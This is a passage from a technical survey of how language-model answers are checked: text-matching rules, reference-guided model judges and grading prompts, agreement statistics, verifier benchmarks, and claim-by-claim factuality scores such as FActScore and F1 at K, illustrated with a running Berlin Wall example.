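Only the last cause leads to false acceptance. In their example, the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The answer says that Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. This answer contains the reference, "F. Scott Fitzgerald", but doesn't say who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

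### When exact match falls and accuracy does not

A change in writing style can look like a loss of knowledge. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The reward for each answer was the probability assigned to it by a second model, SanSi, without access to the reference answer. SanSi can run its layers over the input once or several times, and the researchers compared rewards from one pass with rewards from eight.

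After training, answers to 3,000 test questions were scored with text rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model that was given the reference answers, also graded each answer.

| | Before training | One-pass reward | Eight-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 32.5% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| Token F1 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 47.3 |
| Graded correct | 37.0% | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Average answer length | 2.6 words | 5.5 words | 3.6 words |

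With the one-pass reward, exact match fell by more than two thirds because the answers became longer, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Containment, by contrast, rose from 34.5% to between 37.5% and 39.5% in the three training runs. With the eight-pass reward, exact match did not reflect a real improvement of 15 points.

Part of the cause was a text rule in the reward. Gan and colleagues treated two answers as the same option if their token F1 was at least 0.8. In one of their examples, the answer is "Dr. Socrates (1935)" and the reference is "Dr. Socrates". The answer has three words, the reference has two, and they share two. Their F1 is therefore exactly 0.8, so the reward could not favour the shorter version.

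The grader, which was a model, marked as wrong all 499 answers that the researchers had moved to the wrong question, which is evidence that it was not too generous. It also gave 97.4% of 500 answers the same label when they reworded the instructions. It labelled at most 0.7% of answers as hedged under any reward, so the extra words were not multiple guesses. It accepted all 9,144 answers that matched a reference exactly, which is good evidence that exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer.

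### Error rates in mathematics and science

Checkers for mathematics add rules for fractions, symbols and equivalent expressions. Studies usually describe these checkers' errors with precision and recall, calculated over whole answers rather than words. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labeled each solution by comparing it with the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. All three checkers had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Average recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset.

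Recall was also lower on answers from stronger language models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A rule-based checker can therefore understate how much better the stronger model is. On general science questions, recall dropped below 60%, and Hugging Face's checker accepted 47% of correct answers. Results from mathematics don't carry over to subjects where answers contain more words and units.

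Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also found that checkers reject correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

Some of these rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a checker error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same Hugging Face program with different settings, yet disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the program's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

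These percentages show that "checked by rule" is too vague a description, but not how much a published score would change, because language models do not produce such rewrites at the same rates. Xin recommends reporting the checker's name, version and extraction settings. Counting crashes separately also helps. One checker gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted all the others, so a user who counted its crashes as rejections would misidentify the fault.

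A user can run a small version of this test in minutes by comparing every reference answer with itself, then with a copy that has a full stop or line break added at the end. Any rejection is an error to fix before scoring real candidates.

### Questions that suit text rules

Text rules are the right choice when the correct answer can be written in only a few ways. Numbers and dates usually qualify once the code can read their formats. Answers from a closed list, such as the planets or the options in a multiple-choice question, also qualify because someone can write down every accepted name. A fixed output format helps with all of these. Text rules are not suitable for explanations, reasons or descriptions, even with a long list of accepted variants.

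For the Berlin question, a rule written for years works better than any of the general ones: find every four-digit year in the candidate and accept it if 1989 is the only one. This accepts A and B and rejects C, D and E, as the marking rule requires. It still makes mistakes:

- It rejects "The Wall went up in 1961 and fell in 1989", which is correct.
- It accepts "It was not 1989", which is wrong.
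- It accepts "1989 or 90", because "90" has only two digits.

Applying the rule only to a marked final answer would fix the first problem and probably the second. The third needs another rule, and each new rule needs testing on real answers.

Strict rules make most of their mistakes by rejecting correct answers, so Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and then used a language model to recheck only the rejected answers.

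## Checking answers with a model that sees the reference

A text rule compares words, so it rejects "the photosynthetic process" when the reference is "photosynthesis". A language model can compare meanings. It takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer as input, and outputs whether the candidate agrees with the reference. It needs the question because whether two answers agree can depend on what was asked. If the reference is "9 November 1989", the candidate "1989" is enough for a question about the year but not for one about the date.

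A model that is given the reference can mark an answer about when the Berlin Wall fell without having learned the date in training. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reference helps by having twelve language models mark 2,000 answers, half of them correct, with and without it. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, marked 95.8% of the answers correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Ten of the other models were between 5.6 and 19 percentage points less accurate without the reference. The twelfth, which has only 1 billion parameters, did slightly worse than guessing both with and without it.

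Yan and colleagues also tested six ordinary reward models, which don't see the reference. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would pick the correct one half the time. The four general models scored the correct answer higher on 62% to 70% of the questions, and the two specialised models did so on 76% and 78%.

### Four kinds of checker

The smallest change is to give a reward model the reference as a third input. The scoring layer stays the same, but the model trains on answers marked "correct" or "incorrect" instead of on preference pairs:

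P(correct) = σ(s(x, y*, y))

Here x is the question, y* is the reference, y is the candidate and s is the score. A score of zero means the candidate has a 50% chance of being correct. Unlike preference scores, these scores have the same zero point for every question, so one cutoff can be used for a whole dataset.

A prompted judge needs no training, and you can change its marking rule just by editing the prompt. A verifier trained on many marked answers is often smaller and cheaper to run, but its marking rule is encoded in its weights, so changing the rule requires retraining.

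Some verifiers give only a verdict, as a single token, while others write out their reasoning first. Reasoning does not always help. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) ran a trained verifier called CompassVerifier both ways on a set of hard cases. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, was right 88.9% of the time when it answered directly and 86.5% when it reasoned first, and reasoning used about 213 tokens per verdict instead of one. The smaller version also did better without reasoning.

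Reasoning helps more when the checker has to work something out, such as whether two formulas give the same number. The fourth kind of checker does this by writing a short program, running it, and basing its verdict on the result.

### Writing a grading prompt

The usual starting point is the prompt OpenAI published for SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, print it in full and call it the de facto standard. It asks for one of three marks:

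- **Correct:** the answer contains all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** something in the answer contradicts the reference, even if the answer expresses doubt about it.
- **Not attempted:** the important information is missing, but nothing contradicts the reference.

The third mark, "not attempted", separates admissions of not knowing from made-up answers. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is what Barack Obama's children are named. "Malia" alone is marked incorrect because it leaves out Sasha. An answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other daughter is marked "not attempted".

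The rest of the prompt deals with awkward cases. An answer may leave out anything the question makes obvious, so "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" as the home of OpenAI. Small misspellings of a person's name don't matter. A number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so if the reference is 120k, 115k and 124k pass and 113k fails. "More than 50k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

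In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave human markers a shorter set of rules and told them to act like a teacher grading an exam. An answer is correct if it means the same as any of the reference answers. Padding does not count against it, nor does extra information that is true and consistent with the rest of the answer. An answer that is too vague, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20", is incorrect. Markers who felt they did not know enough to decide could write "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and the researchers then reviewed the case.

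A grading prompt for the Berlin question can borrow from both:

1. Label the question, the reference and the candidate, and tell the judge to mark the candidate against the reference, not against its own knowledge.
2. Accept any wording or date format with the same meaning, including a more precise answer such as "9 November 1989".
3. Ignore added detail unless it contradicts the year. (For long answers, where the detail matters, each claim needs its own check.)
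4. Accept an answer that expresses doubt but settles on 1989. Mark an answer that offers several years as incorrect.
5. Treat years as exact. A judge might otherwise read a reference of "1990" as having three significant figures and accept 1988.
6. Use "not attempted" for an answer that names no year and says nothing that rules out the reference.
7. Ask for a single letter as the verdict, so that a program can read it.

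The table shows the marks a careful person would give the five candidates and three further answers under each of three sets of written rules. The marks are not the output of a model.

| Answer | SimpleQA prompt | Human guidelines | Berlin prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1989. | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| B: 1989, with the protests | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| C: 1991, with the Soviet Union | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
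| D: 1989 or 1990 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| E: 1991. | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "The late 1980s" | Not attempted | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "1989, the year after Gorbachev resigned" | Unclear | Incorrect | Correct |

D is incorrect under the SimpleQA prompt, because an example answer in that prompt lists the right pair of names among other possible pairs and is marked incorrect. In the revised prompt by Haas and colleagues, the same kind of answer is "not attempted". The choice changes the share of attempted answers that are correct, but not the share of all answers that are correct, so results from the two prompts are not quite comparable.

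The grade for the last answer is unclear because the SimpleQA prompt forbids contradictions of the reference in one place and "incorrect information" in another. The false claim about Gorbachev is incorrect information, but it doesn't contradict the reference answer, 1989. Two judges could reasonably grade it differently, which is a good reason to spell out whether such claims count against an answer.

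More instructions don't always improve a judge's verdicts, though. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts of about 45 to 300 tokens. When the prompt included detailed guidelines, the strongest judges agreed with people slightly more often, but the weaker judges agreed less often. A small judge may need a shorter prompt, and the only way to find out is to compare its verdicts with human marks on the same answers.

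### How closely judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task so that disagreements would point to faults in the judges. Nine language models answered 400 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, and both people and eleven judges marked the answers. Three people independently marked a sample of 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time.

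Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 80% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 80% of the time without reading a word. Scott's π, a statistic from 1955, corrects for this:

π = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The shares of "correct" and "incorrect" marks are each averaged over the two markers, and pₑ is the sum of the squares of these two averages. If a person and a judge each mark 80% of the answers correct and agree on 90% of them, pₑ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and π is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

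The human markers reached 0.96. The best judges were two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, at 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.87. The containment test reached 0.64. These judges date from 2024, so their scores are a lower bound for current models.

The judges had the most trouble catching answers that were too vague. In a hand-checked sample, GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of these, compared with 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing. Llama-3 70B, the only other judge in that check, caught 23% and 97%. The main prompt asked only whether the response was correct given the references, without mentioning vagueness, so the judges may have applied a more generous rule than the human markers did. Whether or not they did, the fix is to state the rule and then test whether the judge follows it.

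A judge can also rank models correctly while misjudging their accuracy. The containment test scored all nine models lower than people did, by up to 21.5 points, but ranked them in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). One Llama judge's scores were mostly within 4 points of the human ones, but it scored one model 7.5 points too high, and its rank correlation was lower, at 0.93. Someone who only wants to know which model is best may not need the judge with the highest agreement with human judgments.

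Several judges can vote on whether an answer is correct. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, gave three language models the question, the reference and the answer, and took the majority verdict. On 100 questions from each of three datasets, the vote usually agreed with people more closely than a single judge did. Voting didn't remove mistakes that the judges shared. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, people marked 55% of one model's answers correct, while the three judges marked only 48% correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to be wrong about the same answers.

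### VerifyBench and its hard subset

Trivia answers are short and mostly easy to mark. VerifyBench covers harder material from 41 collections of mathematics, logic and general reasoning questions. Yan and colleagues kept questions whose answer is a number, an expression, a multiple-choice option or a short piece of text, and excluded open-ended ones. Twenty-two language models each answered 8,000 questions. A Llama model provisionally marked the answers, and at least two people then checked four answers per question. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

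To build the hard subset, the researchers had five language models mark answers from a pool of about 1.45 million. People then marked a selection of the answers on which the models had split three to two, and the 1,000 that remained became the hard subset.

| Checker | Kind | Short text answers | All answers | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Text rules | 51.6% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
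| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 72.4% | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 90.8% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Judge | 92.6% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 91.4% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained verifier | 89.4% | 92.6% | 87.9% |

The short text answers are the most like answers to ordinary factual questions. The text rules, designed for mathematics, were barely better than guessing on these, while the large judges were right about nine times in ten. GPT-4o did worse when agreement depended on meaning (85%) than when the answer was a specific name or term (93%).

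Of the hard subset's 1,000 answers, 709 are incorrect, so a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o's 72.6% is only slightly better than that, and the text rules probably reach 76.0% in large part because they tend to reject answers. The subset also puts the five models used to select it, including Qwen3-32B, at a disadvantage. Either two or three of the five were right about each answer, so their average accuracy is about 60% at most. Neither of the two best checkers in the table was used in the selection.

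Many of the remaining mistakes came from requiring answers to match the reference's form too strictly. Judges rejected lists with the right values in a different order, even where order didn't matter, and formulas that were equal to the reference but not simplified.

### Verifiers that calculate

CoSineVerifier addresses the second of these mistakes. Feng, An and colleagues gave a small 4-billion-parameter model access to a Python interpreter and a unit converter. When two answers might be equal, such as a formula and a decimal, the model can write code to compute both and compare the results.

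The model had to learn when to use a tool. It first imitated about 29,000 examples in which using a tool led to the right verdict. After this stage, 76% of the verdicts it reached with a tool were right. It then learned by trial and error, with a bonus for a correct verdict that used a tool and a penalty for a wrong verdict that didn't. After this second stage, 90% of its verdicts with a tool were right.

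In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) use ordinary code for calculations and a judge for everything else. They ran a checker on 5,000 marked answers and had GPT-5.5 propose rules for recurring kinds of mistakes. One rule covers missing units. If the question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is "6.79 Nm", the rule accepts "6.79" because the question already specifies the unit. They used a code rule only if it made no wrong decisions on the 5,000 answers.

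Each rule can accept, reject or abstain, and the judge, GPT-5.4-Mini, grades only the answers on which every rule abstains. The rules decided 32% of the answers in four test sets and corrected 149 of the judge's mistakes. Average accuracy rose from 91.0% with the standard prompts to 93.1%. Improving the prompt without adding rules raised it only to 91.3%.

The table is from the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. The last column is a set of science questions.

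| Checker | VerifyBench | Hard subset | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| CoSineVerifier-4B, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, prompted | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| AutoVerifier, rules then GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% |

The tools seem to help most on science questions, where answers contain units and constants. CoSineVerifier beats CompassVerifier-32B on all three sets with far fewer parameters. AutoVerifier's lead over CoSineVerifier is too small to be meaningful, since the hard subset has about 1,000 answers and chance alone can move a score near 92% by 1.7 points in either direction.

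Many of these scores come from different papers, and the set-up can matter more than the choice of checker. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on the hard subset in tests by Yan and colleagues and 84.6% in tests by Feng, An and colleagues. The 12-point difference must come from the prompt, the model version or the settings.

Tools add little for a question like the Berlin one, because there is nothing to compute. A prompted judge or a small trained verifier is enough, and an exact-match rule can settle the easy cases first.

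### False acceptance and false rejection

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a checker more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Lee and colleagues report separate rates for correct and wrong answers to short factual questions from Natural Questions. Each question had one sentence giving the reference answer and another giving a believable wrong answer, and the judges marked both using the SimpleQA prompt.

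| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The three open models were much too lenient, while GPT-4o was slightly too strict. Llama-3.1-8B accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, so it would often pass a sentence like C. On questions from the same source, the text rules that Wang and colleagues tested rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 4% of wrong ones. GPT-5 made far fewer errors of both kinds, but on easier material, since this test used clean, direct sentences while Wang and colleagues used whatever the chatbots had produced.

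Error rates are higher in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. In another study, a mathematics reward model used as a checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Model-based checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers, while text rules tend to reject too many correct ones, but the exceptions are large enough that users have to measure both rates for their own checker.

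Some judges also accept answers that have no content at all, so the test set should include a few of those.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge is instructed to follow the reference, even if the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training, for example by saying that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 instead of 1989. Lee and colleagues created this conflict on purpose by taking questions from four datasets and replacing the references with wrong ones. Some replacements were random but of the same type as the original, so a person replaced a person. Others were believable mistakes written by GPT-5. Each of 13 judges then marked a sentence that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge was right if it accepted whichever sentence matched the reference it was given and rejected the other.

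The table shows the results for science questions with random replacements.

| Judge | Accuracy, right reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | Accepts the false answer that matches the wrong reference | Rejects the true answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
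| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o's 49.8% comes from rejecting nearly every answer, not from guessing. It presumably rejected the false answers because they contradicted what it had learned in training, and it rejected the true ones because they did not match the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B relied mostly on its training and accepted 77% of the true answers despite the mismatch.

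Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. Judges lost almost no accuracy when the replacement was an answer they believed. They lost more on stable facts than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to hold firmly. The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where reasoning before giving a verdict had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overruled the reference.

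Different prompts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost on the science questions when the reference was wrong.

| Prompt | Random replacement | Believable replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown examples with wrong references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |

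The failure is severe in some judges and nearly absent in at least one, so it is a fault to test for rather than a limit on the method. Lee and colleagues conclude that it reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges, since neither better prompts nor larger models removed it. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures for GPT-5, which lost 2.3 points on the science questions and never more than 2.8 in any of the eight combinations of dataset and replacement. Ignorance of the facts alone does not explain this small loss, because the researchers kept only believable replacements that all 13 judges, including GPT-5, had recognised as wrong. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3, although the same kind of training hardly helped a model with 4 billion parameters.

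The random replacements also exaggerate the danger, because real reference errors are usually believable, like "K'iche'" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico. In one random replacement, Bing Russell, an American actor, replaces the villain of *The Jungle Book*. With believable replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell to 77.1% and GPT-5's only to 98.1%.

A judge should accept an answer that matches the reference, even when the reference is wrong. Overruling a wrong reference does bring the judge closer to the truth, but its memory is generally a poor substitute for a reference, as the losses in the test by Yan and colleagues show. If it overrules references without flagging it, readers of the final accuracy can't tell which answers it marked against the dataset and which against its own memory. GPT-4o's behaviour has the drawbacks of both approaches, because it still fails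 a correct answer when the reference is faulty.

A better arrangement is to ask the judge for both a verdict that strictly follows the reference and a flag, with a short reason, if the reference seems wrong or out of date. The flag does not change the verdict. A person checks flagged references against a reliable source, corrects them where necessary, and runs all the candidates again so that the corrections apply to every model.

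Rejected answers deserve the most attention, because many of those marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with a much better checker, AutoVerifier. They examined 80 of the cases in which it still disagreed with the test sets' marks. In 53 of them the mark was faulty or the question was ambiguous, and in the other 27 the checker was wrong. Once a checker is right about 93% of the time, many of its apparent errors may be errors in the data.

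For the Berlin question with the reference "1991", the judge should accept C and E, reject A, B and D, and flag the reference. Once someone changes the reference back to "1989", the judge should accept A and B and reject the rest. If the verdicts do not change with the reference, the judge is using its own knowledge instead of the reference. Swapping the references on about 50 questions is a quick way to check this.

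## Checking long answers claim by claim

A single verdict suits a short answer, but a long one can contain the right answer and several false statements. Suppose a language model answers the Berlin question like this:

> The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. East Germany had started building it in 1961, so it stood for 28 years. On 9 November, the East German official Günter Schabowski announced new travel rules. Crowds gathered at the border crossings, and the guards opened them that night. About 40,000 people crossed in the first hour. Gorbachev resigned a month later.

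The answer gives 1989 as the year, so it passes the rule for the Berlin question. But the model made up the figure of 40,000, and Gorbachev resigned in 1991, not 1989. A stricter rule that allowed no false statements would fail both this answer and one that is entirely wrong. Claim-level checking instead judges each statement separately.

### Splitting and labelling

The usual procedure has five steps:

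1. Split the answer into claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Look for evidence, either in a chosen set of documents or on the web.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the evidence doesn't settle it.
5. Combine the labels into a score.

For the long Berlin answer, steps 1 to 4 might give this:

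| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | Supported |
| 2 | East Germany started building the Berlin Wall in 1961. | Supported |
| 3 | The Berlin Wall stood for 28 years. | Supported |
| 4 | The East German official Günter Schabowski announced new travel rules on 9 November 1989. | Supported |
| 5 | Crowds gathered at Berlin's border crossings on 9 November 1989. | Supported |
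| 6 | Guards opened Berlin's border crossings on the night of 9 November 1989. | Supported |
| 7 | About 40,000 people crossed the Berlin border in the first hour. | Unsupported |
| 8 | Mikhail Gorbachev resigned in December 1989. | Contradicted |

Six of the eight claims, or 75%, have support. This score depends partly on how the answer is split into claims. If Schabowski's job counted as a separate claim, the score would be seven out of nine, or 78%.

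Language models usually split the answers into claims, and they rarely distort what an answer says. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found that one misstated the original answer and 13 made no sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor.

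Splitting an answer into too few claims can hide errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring mistake in which a checker accepts a statement with several parts because the evidence supports some of them. Human annotators may make the same mistake. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summary sentences that annotators had labeled faithful to their source. Five automatic judges all agreed that at least one part lacked support in 13.9% of these sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A manual review of 20 flagged sentences confirmed nine of the errors, so the judges were often too strict, but some of the human labels were also wrong.

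### FActScore and SAFE

Two methods established this way of scoring long answers. In the first, *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a split of each biography into claims, annotators revised it, and other annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported claims per biography, leaving out biographies that a system declined to write.

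| System | Biographies written | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Checking claims separately is still worthwhile, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, so checking only the opening sentences would overestimate accuracy.

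Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, which needed source passages to be accurate. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without passages, it estimated a score of 82.1%, almost double the human figure. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

The best automatic version for each system came within 2 points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three. A close average can also hide many wrong labels that cancel out. For example, labelling claims at random would have given InstructGPT 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score.

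Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced the second method, SAFE, in 2024. It extends the procedure beyond biographies and replaces the fixed source with web searches. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references, drops irrelevant claims, and checks the rest.

SAFE is slow because it runs five searches per claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE took about 29 minutes and $0.49 per answer, and agreed with human annotators on 84.5% of claims. The paper's own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and falls back to Google, with one search per claim. BAFE agreed with human annotators more often and cost less than a seventh as much.

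### Factual precision and F1 at K

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that have support:

P = S / T

Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. Precision alone favours answers that make few claims. Candidate A, "1989.", makes one claim and scores 1.00, while the long Berlin answer scores 0.75. A model can also raise its precision by leaving out low-confidence claims.

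Recall adds a reward for saying enough. It requires a target, K, for the number of true claims wanted:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K combines the two:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support

*FactCorrector* (2026) credits this measure to the SAFE paper. The formula resembles token F1 but counts claims instead of words. Any K supported claims earn full recall, because the measure doesn't compare the answer with a list of required facts.

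The table compares three answers at several values of K. The padded answer consists of "1989" and seven true but irrelevant statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany."

| Answer | Supported claims | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1989." | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Long Berlin answer | 6 of 8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Padded answer | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

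At K = 8, the long answer's precision and recall are both 0.75, so its F1 is also 0.75. A has perfect precision but a recall of 1/8, so its F1 is 0.22. At K = 1, both answers have full recall, and A scores higher because it contains no errors.

K therefore determines whether the measure rewards length. For these two answers, the short one scores higher only at K = 1. A question that asks for one fact needs K = 1, while a biography needs a much higher K.

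When S is less than K, F1 at K can even reward guessing. The formula then simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 8, the long Berlin answer would gain on average from any new claim with more than a 37.5% chance of support, even one that is more likely false than true.

Neither measure weights claims by importance. An eight-claim answer could give the wrong year for the fall of the Wall, make one other mistake, and still have a precision of 0.75. When a question has a known answer, the claim that answers it needs a separate check against the reference.

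Newer methods try to account for how important each claim is. VetScore weights claims by the harm an error could cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how much of the list an answer covers, giving more weight to important facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of yes-or-no checks still can't represent how facts are ordered or grouped. For example, an answer could state all the events of 9 November correctly but in the wrong order.

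### Recent results with claim-level scores

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested five published methods of training models to be more factual. They applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the answers with VeriScore, a 2024 successor to SAFE that extracts only claims a search could verify. None of the methods gave a substantial improvement.

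The table shows results for about 490 biographies with K = 20. The last three columns count only supported claims that are relevant to the request.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported and relevant | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

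FAITH had the highest precision because training had reduced its biographies to about three words. Its F1 and number of claims both reveal the problem. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the score together with the number of claims and the share of questions a model declines to answer.

Without the relevance filter, VeriScore counts any supported claim, including irrelevant ones like those in the padded Berlin answer. About two fifths of the long answers contained irrelevant claims. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for other requests. These drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims, because the language model used as the filter often removed relevant claims too.

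Filler matters even more when developers train on the score. FactGRPO's main reward, S / (1 + T), rises with every extra supported claim, so a model can increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements. Claim-level scoring still has a length bias in this case, but it favors more verifiable statements rather than more words.

The score also depends on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the models' ranking changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

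Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. As with reference answers, a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because a search can miss evidence for a true claim.

### Support and truth

As with the TREC answers, a claim can agree with its evidence and still be false. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "When was the novel 1984 written?" The supplied document gives 1949 as the publication date, and the answer states that George Orwell wrote the novel in 1949. The paper treats the answer as wrong because Orwell wrote the book in 1948. A checker that overlooks the difference between writing and publishing could accept it.

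A sentence can also be true without support from the documents. If the documents about Berlin cover only the construction of the Wall, they don't support the claim that it fell in 1989, but the claim is still true.

Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to judge each sentence in an answer by first deciding whether the documents support it, then reasoning about what this implies, and finally deciding whether the sentence is true. The reasoning step lets the model use knowledge from its training when the documents are unreliable.

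The data came from a Chinese search engine and contained about 93,000 sentences in 8,648 answers. One annotator labeled each sentence by comparing it with the documents. A second saw that label, checked the facts using the web and other sources, and wrote a short explanation.

Only about 12% of the test sentences were wrong, so overall accuracy would mean little. Ma and colleagues therefore measured precision and recall for finding wrong sentences, combined as F1:

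| Model | F1 for wrong sentences |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.26 |
| Truth label for each sentence | 0.32 |
| Support label, then truth label | 0.32 |
| Support label, reasoning, then truth label | 0.34 |
| The same with further training | 0.34 |

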